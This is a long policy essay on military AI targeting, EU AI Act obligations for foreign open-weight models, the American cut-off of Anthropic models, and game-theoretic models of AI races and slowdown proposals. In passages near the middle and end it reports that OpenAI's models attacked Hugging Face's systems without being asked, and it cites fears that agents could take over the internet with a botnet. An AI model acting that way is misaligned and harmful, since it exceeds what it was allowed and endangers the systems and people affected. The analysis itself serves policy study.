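- Officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three CNN sources, who said the alerts were built into the Pentagon's own targeting software.
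- The military relied too much on AI and moved too fast. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

The first two explanations are compatible and have better evidence. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asks why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should come off. If so, AI did not discover the target, but it could still have moved an old entry up the list or set a pace that made rechecking seem too slow. But if CNN's sources are right, software gave the correct warning and people overrode it, which is the reverse of automation bias.

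In May, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that the admiral in charge had given another reason for the investigation's slow progress. He said it was complex because the school lay on an active cruise missile base. The base might explain why the site interested planners, but it doesn't excuse the failure to notice a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require whatever tools an army uses.

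Investigators submitted their findings to the responsible command in April. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still had not published them by 26 November. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Maven ranked the school as a target, whether Claude processed any information about it, or who decided to bypass the warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any.

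### Israeli AI policy and limits on military use

Israel regulates civilian AI lightly. *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence*, which the government issued in 2023, recommends leaving regulation to each sector's own authorities, so the banking regulator would deal with AI in lending. It also recommends matching rules to risk and preferring "soft" tools such as guidance. According to Nemko Digital's *AI Regulation in Israel*, no AI-specific law was in force in September 2025, though privacy law applied. In February 2026, the privacy regulator issued guidance on techniques for protecting personal data in AI systems, according to Morrison Foerster.

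The government has since done more to promote AI than to restrict it. In October 2025 it announced a National AI Directorate in the prime minister's office, headed by a reserve brigadier general, and in May 2026 it approved the directorate's first work plan (JNS's *Israel launches new AI strategy* (2026)). The Jerusalem Post reports that the directorate hopes to favour home-developed systems over foreign ones and to avoid "over regulation". Funding may be an obstacle. An earlier programme had at most 500 million shekels, about $134 million, for 2023 to 2026 (the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel’s New AI Policy*), which would not have paid for the compute to train one leading model.

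None of this civilian guidance limits the army. Israel has argued that the existing laws of war are enough and has resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It attended the first large intergovernmental summit on military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, but did not endorse the closing call to action.

A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered Lavender, because an officer approved each target. A rule that only required a human decision would not have changed much either, since a 20-second check could satisfy it. A rule would affect the practices the officers described only if it specified how much time and information the reviewer needs.

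### Whether war makes states want open weights

A technology company can restrict a foreign government's use of its services without an order from its own government, but its terms have little force when a competitor will take the customer. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit, although Washington had not ordered it to. The withdrawal applied only to that unit and concerned surveillance, not bombing. The defence ministry kept many Microsoft products and still wanted to maintain the relationship in May 2026, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

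In Anthropic's dispute with its own government, by contrast, the customer punished the supplier for its terms. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but its terms didn't rule out using it to select targets in Iran. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The military had months to phase them out, so Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven when the strikes started.

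These cases support the idea that a state at war wants a supply nobody can interrupt, but give much less support to the idea that it will get this from open weights. Israel has used contracts instead. Globes reports that its agreements with rival cloud companies contain protections that make it hard for the companies to cancel unilaterally. Open weights would also not have solved Unit 8200's main problem, which was storage. The Guardian reported that the unit had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers, roughly 8,000 times the size of the compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

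Downloaded models could replace the translation and transcription services, and Israel has the skills to adapt them. In 2024, the Israeli research centre Dicta published DictaLM 2.0, a civilian Hebrew model built on Mistral's weights. Press reports in March 2025 described a language model that Unit 8200 was training on intercepted Arabic conversations, but there is no good public evidence that it, or any other Israeli military model, started from published weights. The Chinese military's tender for models to run on a network cut off from the internet remains better evidence that armies value downloadable models.

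A developer that publishes its weights also gives up the leverage that Microsoft used. Meta's ban on military use did not stop the ChatBIT researchers, and in November 2024 Meta lifted the ban for American defence agencies. A developer that wants to influence how armies use its models has to keep the weights closed, but Anthropic's ignorance about Minab suggests that it may still not know what an army does with them.

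## How Europe regulates AI while depending on foreign models

Israel guards against losing a supplier mainly through contracts. The European Union has a different kind of power over AI companies because it can set conditions for selling to its roughly 450 million people, but it builds few of the models it regulates. In June 2026, an American order cut off European customers from Anthropic's best models, and the EU had no say in the decision.

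### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video.

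The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives developers of such models four duties:

- keep technical documentation on training and testing, and show it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

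Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, but not from the duties on copyright and training data. For a model to qualify, its developer must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer can't charge for it. But the developer can keep the training code and the training data itself secret.

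A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

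Some of these duties fit open weights badly, and testing before release is much more useful. Moonshot can't report an incident on a server it doesn't know about, and protecting weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Lawmakers justified this partly by the role of public international law in military matters, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*. A European version of Lavender would therefore fall outside the Act. But the exclusion covers systems, so the Act still applies to a model on general sale even if an army also uses it. The boundary is less clear for policing because national security is hard to separate from public security, as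 an article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, points out. A program for finding terrorists might be exempt when an intelligence service uses it but regulated when a police force does.

### How the Act applies to a Chinese open-weight model

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful test case for how the AI Act applies to foreign models. The Act covers companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the Commission counts a download as putting a model on the market.

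Whether Moonshot gets the open-source exemption depends first on whether training Kimi K3.1 Pro took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of data, so a model with 104 billion active parameters would cross that threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025, so the new model is very probably over the threshold. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's V3, from late 2024, used about a third of the threshold amount.

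Moonshot could reply that its model was three months behind the best closed ones and so didn't match "the most advanced models". The argument would be awkward for a company that advertises frontier performance, but not absurd, and the Commission would have to decide whether to accept it. Even if it did, Moonshot might still fail the licence test. Some Chinese developers require large commercial users to sign separate agreements, which is hard to reconcile with the condition that open-source developers don't charge.

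Responsibility for the model then depends on what Moonshot and its users do.

| Situation | Who is responsible for the model |
|---|---|
| Moonshot offers the weights for download in the EU | Moonshot |
| Moonshot clearly rules out use in the EU, and a company sells a product there that contains the model | That company |
| A company modifies the model with more than a third of the original training compute | That company, for its modification |
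| A company does ordinary fine-tuning | Still Moonshot |

The rule on excluded use, described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, could be harsh on small companies. A start-up might become responsible for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and it would have to summarise training data it had never seen. Moonshot could create this situation by adding a sentence to its licence excluding use in the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4 already denied rights to the model to companies based in the EU, though not to people using products that contain it.

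The one-third rule has the opposite problem, because its high limit leaves the most worrying kind of modification, the removal of safeguards, outside this part of the Act. When outsiders don't know how much compute the original model took, as is often the case, the limit for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. That is about as much as DeepSeek used for V3. Removing a model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of compute, perhaps a thousandth of the limit, so someone who strips them from Kimi K3.1 Pro and republishes it takes on none of the duties of a model developer. Lawmakers had a good reason for the high limit, since a low one would have imposed heavy paperwork on hospitals and small firms.

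Enforcement against Moonshot would also be difficult. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with no offices in Europe might not pay. The Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw the model, but Europeans who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. In practice, the pressure would fall on European customers, whose lawyers would be reluctant to let them build on a banned model.

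The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days before the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That month OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to 第一财经's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

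The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But critics within Europe have faulted enforcement for its pace and lack of resources, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

Chinese developers have given few signs so far of how they will respond. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that roughly 190 organisations had signed a voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content by early August, none of them Chinese model developers. The only Chinese signatory it names is the computer maker Lenovo. That code is separate from the duties on models, so not signing it doesn't prove that Moonshot or DeepSeek will ignore those duties. Chinese developers may also face conflicting demands, because the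 technical documentation Brussels can request might contain technology covered by China's draft export controls.

### The timetable and the omnibus

The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* and the Commission's separate deadlines for general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies | Changed by the omnibus? |
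|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First banned practices, such as social scoring | No |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models | No |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model developers; labelling rules | Older generative systems got four more months for machine-readable marks |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | New |
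| 2 August 2027 | Duties on models released before August 2025 | No |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Delayed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed from August 2027 |

The rules for general-purpose models were already in force in December 2026, though the original versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1 had until August 2027 to comply. The omnibus kept the open-source exemption and the 10²⁵ threshold. The delays help companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes, many of them European, but do almost nothing for developers of frontier models.

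The new ban is one of the few parts of the Act that deal directly with the removal of safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires developers of AI systems to take reasonable measures against foreseeable ways around their safeguards, but only when these need no "significant technical modification". What a developer should do after reported misuse also depends partly on whether the system was released as open source. A developer probably wouldn't be liable for every stranger who retrains its published image model.

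It's harder to say how much concerns about competitiveness contributed to the delays. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, a year after a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that regulation was holding back European technology companies. Raposo notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that politicians promoted the omnibus as "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only gained time.

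The official reasons for the delay are administrative. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The law's preamble does mention competitiveness, but as a reason to help companies that must follow both the Act and older product-safety laws. The administrative explanation has good support, since by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for doing so, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their national contact points. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers split the AI proposals from a larger package to beat the August deadline, and that they beat it by six days.

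Because standards were missing, the EU would probably have needed some delay even without any worry about American or Chinese rivals. But it also shrank the list of AI components that count as high-risk and softened the duty to train staff. The missing standards didn't require those changes, and the desire to spare European companies explains them better.

### What Europe has of its own

Europe is behind in both AI computing capacity and start-up funding. The EU hosts 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, according to *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* by the Brussels think tank CFG. In the first half of 2024, EU companies received only 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups.

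CFG says Mistral's models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese models on standard benchmarks and cost more per token. Mistral's models are still good enough for much office work. The company also offers customers a supplier that answers to a European government, which no American or Chinese company can. It publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed.

Public projects mostly supply hardware. The EU runs 19 "AI Factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and would provide initial funding for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Even five would together hold fewer processors than Colossus 2, a single American site with some 550,000. Europe imports the processors, and its industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry. The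 EU is also funding OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that builds multilingual models, and has announced a Frontier AI Initiative to develop a leading model of its own.

Many European companies buy from abroad instead. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs about 92% by moving to DeepSeek's V3, according to 虎嗅网, and Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into some of its industrial software. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry about companies unknowingly using Chinese AI, since supposedly neutral open-source software may depend on it.

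### The American cut-off of June 2026

European allies already had reason to worry about their access to American technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Washington never enforced, would have given eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced chips. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on that list, and others, such as Poland, would have faced caps.

The order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 was more abrupt. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reconstructs what followed. After Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, businesses that used them through other companies' clouds lost access too, because the order applied to the models' supplier. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos again. Foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

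The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and customers could move to older models or to another American company. The order's political effect was much larger, because it strengthened the case for models that nobody can control. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned Trump and the heads of AI companies that being able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt the companies too, according to 虎嗅网. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo written with the Carnegie Endowment, found that foreign reactions mostly concerned this American "kill switch", even though the order was meant to reduce the security risk from dangerous hacking skills.

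### Whether Chinese weights are a safer choice

Open weights can protect users from losing access to a foreign model. A hospital in Lyon that had stored GLM-5.2 on its own servers could have kept using it despite an American or Chinese order to cut off access. CFG counters that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another".

CFG is right about future versions, but it overstates the similarity. An American company can switch off a hosted model in an afternoon. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing models, Europeans would keep the ones they had already downloaded and fall behind gradually. If no better open model appeared for a year, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from three months to 15, which would matter a lot for defending banks against new attacks but very little for translating documents. Only companies that run their own copies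 have this protection. A company that uses Qwen through Alibaba's cloud can lose access as quickly as others lost Fable.

Washington could also limit access to Chinese models. When American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski saw a risk that the United States would end up controlling both of a dependent country's choices. Hugging Face, for instance, would have to obey an order to remove Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping copies of the weights rather than relying on any website to supply them.

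CFG would rather build up European suppliers. It wants governments to steer some of the EU's €2 trillion in annual public purchasing towards European open-weight developers, and to require stronger evidence of safety before more capable models are released openly. Buying European is a plausible way to keep Mistral and smaller rivals in business without direct subsidies. But CFG concedes that closed models will probably stay better for many tasks, so a hospital that has to buy a European open-weight model may get a weaker product. The release standards would also bind European developers much more reliably than Moonshot.

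### What "Sovereign by necessity?" proposes

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think most countries should give up on training frontier models and seek cheaper forms of independence. On current trends, a training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

| What a country would buy | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
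| Domestic data centres to run open or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Legal control over data, and the right to audit AI systems | Modest |
| An existing open model fine-tuned for the national language | Under $10 million per model |
| Staff who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, but the gap between them and the cost of competing at the frontier is so large that even big errors would not close it.

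Woodward and Rogoyski advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to regularly practise switching to an open-weight model they can run at home. They recognise only the United States and China as producing countries, so their advice, taken literally, would have a European electricity company rely on a Chinese supplier. Two American suppliers and a well-tested fallback seem more sensible for such a company.

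The fallback needs hardware as well as weights. Moonshot recommends 64 chips to run one copy of Kimi K3. At around $40,000 each, they would cost about $2.6 million, before buildings, networking and power. $100 million might therefore pay for 30 copies, enough for a government's most important work but not for a national economy. A smaller model such as GLM-5.2 would be a much cheaper fallback.

The chips are mostly American. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index's conclusion that building national data centres mostly shifts a country's dependence from one American product to another. A ban on chip exports would harm the country more slowly, since chips already installed would keep working, but the country couldn't easily replace or add to them.

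They also want governments to negotiate guarantees with Washington, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Europe's history gives some reason to doubt such promises. The United States could once degrade or deny GPS signals, and Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Stanford FSI reports that many countries don't currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that mutual leverage would matter more than assurances. Europe has leverage, above all through the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips. But a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because the other side will then look for alternatives.

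The paper's main weakness is that it generalises from one short interruption, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge. They reply that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried. Their advice also costs little enough to be worth following even if another cut-off is merely possible. They add that spending on basic security, such as patching old software, would still protect most countries better than training a model.

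### Where the United Kingdom and France differ

**The United Kingdom** is outside the EU, so the AI Act applies to British developers only when they sell in the EU. The government relies more on expertise than on binding rules. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models with the developers' cooperation but, unlike the European Commission, cannot fine developers or restrict a model's sale.

Britain already follows much of Woodward and Rogoyski's advice. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing and £500 million to backing domestic AI companies, and a British consortium planned to release an open-weight national model in late 2026. The consortium is building the model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.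 British customers also lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

**France** must apply the Act like any other member state, and the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Unlike most member states, though, France has a leading developer, Mistral, to protect. In November 2023, in the final negotiations over the Act, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The Act included binding rules anyway, but its open-source exemption gave Mistral some of what it wanted. France has more freedom where the Act doesn't apply, as in defence. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure, which gives the military a supplier that neither the US nor the Chinese government can order to stop.

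## How rivalry changes the rules states set at home

France opposed binding rules for general-purpose models partly to protect Mistral. American opponents of regulation argue more broadly that rules on American developers would give China the lead in AI. When a reporter asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or be regulated, he said he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Rivalry can also lead states to tighten rules, as with chip controls and the proposed limits on American open weights discussed in Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*.

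The argument against safety rules has four steps:

1. Safety rules cost developers time.
2. A rival will not accept the same cost.
3. Whoever leads in AI gains lasting power over everyone else.
4. So the rules must wait.

Some rules slow AI developers down, but others barely do. A company can report an incident while it trains its next model. The 30-day American review, if it were compulsory, would delay each release by a month, but the delays wouldn't add up because developers could keep training during the review. A limit on training, by contrast, is meant to slow developers down.

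The second step is doubtful in China's case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this conclusion, because its targets concern how widely people use AI. Alibaba's chief executive did announce a road map to superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion in investment, but that is one company's plan.

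The third step needs much more support than it usually gets. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Chinese open models have trailed the leading American models by months. A lead that short lasts only if the leader uses it to hold the rival back, or if AI begins to improve itself fast enough to widen the gap.

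Even if all three steps hold, the conclusion doesn't follow unless falling behind is worse than the accidents that haste might cause.

### A model of a race that sacrifices safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up to finish first. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

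A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The variable µ measures how much ability matters in the race relative to carelessness. When µ is large, ability decides the race and a team gains very little by being careless.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s* and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But if it wins, it is also ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

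s = µ / (en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ / (en).

When two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) compete and µ is 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If µ is at least *en*, nobody gains by cutting safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, the weak ones gamble:

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

The overall chance of disaster is then 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise. For the same two rivals, the chance is 50%.

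If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but it gives up just enough safety to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival would choose a safety level of 0.3 and run a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) when µ is below *e*. When µ is larger, as here, the formula adds the term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ), and the two rivals face a 52% chance of disaster.

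| Chance of disaster with µ at 1.5 | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals (e = 1) | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five bitter rivals (e = 1) | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two milder rivals (e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from building a dangerous AI and just as much to gain from cutting corners. Hostility raises the risk by making a rival's success harder to accept. Information about other teams' capabilities raises it because weak teams learn that they need to take risks and strong teams learn that a rival is close behind. However, when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

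Under the formulas, a government that is far ahead also has less reason to cut safety. In the first case, cutting safety by 0.1 raises a team's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points when µ is 1.5, but by only 1 point when µ is 10. If chips largely decide who leads, which is the premise of American export controls, the United States should gain very little by skimping on safety tests.

These percentages are illustrative. The model has one finish line and no governments, and at the highest enmity, human extinction counts as no worse than losing. Its result about information covers only accidents. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two states could go to war, each believing it was stronger. Secrecy might therefore make an accident less likely but a war more likely.

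### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think a race is inevitable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. A more hopeful model is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone. Each prefers to wait for the stag if the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence poses this second kind of problem, which it calls a trust dilemma.

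In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Holding back therefore requires very little trust, almost entirely because a state gains so little by racing alone.

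| Value of racing alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 12 | Racing is better even if restraint is certain |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, so the key question is whether a government would still race if it knew its rival had stopped.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to work out when each game applies. In their model, two states either pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both regard losing control of AI as bad enough, both pause. If they worry less and are nearly level, both race. The cases in between include a stag hunt and a situation that American opponents of a slowdown fear, in which the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible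 makes a pause more attractive, because racing might win nothing.

Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and surveys of experts show a wide range of estimates around the 15%. The paper's more useful result is that governments' beliefs about catastrophe can change which game they are playing. Trump told a conference on 14 September that the danger was "a hoax", according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. A president who really believes that has little reason to hold back, even if China does.

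Speeches are poor evidence of which game a state is in, because even a state in a prisoner's dilemma would urge its rival to slow down. The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping spoke at the White House on 24 September of keeping AI "always under human control". China is behind, so it would gain from an American slowdown whether or not Xi meant it.

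Beijing would give more convincing evidence of a stag hunt if it made a sacrifice, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre or delaying a profitable Chinese model because testers feared losing control of it. If either government sped up after learning that the other had slowed down, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether winning would make a state safer

Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that the beliefs needed to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. They say that anyone who thinks the race is necessary must believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this.

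War is the first danger. A nuclear power that expects a rival's AI to cancel out its deterrent has a reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project is finished. It might hold back if it didn't know what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It might not know about the project, but something that large would be very hard to hide. Or it might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because it keeps the nuclear power in the race if it works and gives it more reason to attack if it fails.

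**Loss of control** also becomes more likely. Only a sudden jump in AI ability would give a state a decisive advantage, because other states could keep pace with gradual progress. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system.

Concentration of power would threaten the winning country's own political system. Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat China's army would also have an overwhelming advantage over Congress and the courts.

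Katzke and Futerman themselves supply the best reply to their argument. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, building is the rational choice. Katzke and Futerman answer that the two states could instead agree that neither will build superintelligence. With these numbers, the agreement would be better than building only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

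The arithmetic also leaves out the danger of racing itself. If racing added a 15% chance of an equally terrible war or a Chinese victory, its total risk would be about 24%, and holding back would be better even without an agreement. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the calculation can't settle the dispute, but it shows what the two sides disagree about.

Critics of a slowdown mostly object to the United States stopping alone. Leavy (2026) makes this complaint in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). The objection is a good one, but it is weak against a deal that binds both sides.

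Katzke and Futerman's argument has a gap too, since it doesn't apply to people who expect AI to bring large but gradual advantages. But those people have less reason to fear safety rules, because a few months' delay wouldn't make a country lose a long competition.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. On 12 September, he put more weight on care and asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

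He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face's systems in July without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
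2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he says the United States could take that time without losing its lead. Both can be true only under conditions he doesn't control. The best Chinese open models were three to ten months behind in late 2026, so a year's delay by the United States would use up its lead unless Chinese companies slowed down too. Some would slow anyway if they depend on distilling American models, and tighter chip controls might hold back others. Even so, the third step of the plan looks more necessary than optional.

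*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed an American law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still rejected a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He therefore accepts that leading in AI matters enormously but denies that safety rules have to wait.

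### American rules and bills

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Six months later, the White House declared in its AI Action Plan that the AI race was "America's to win". The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework to Congress, but it had not become law by July 2026. The June 2026 executive order let developers decide whether to show officials their models before release. When the administration cut off Anthropic's models that month, it had to use export law because there was no federal AI safety law.

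OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's essay. Trump conceded to reporters that "we can put guardrails" but did not specify any. The next day he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

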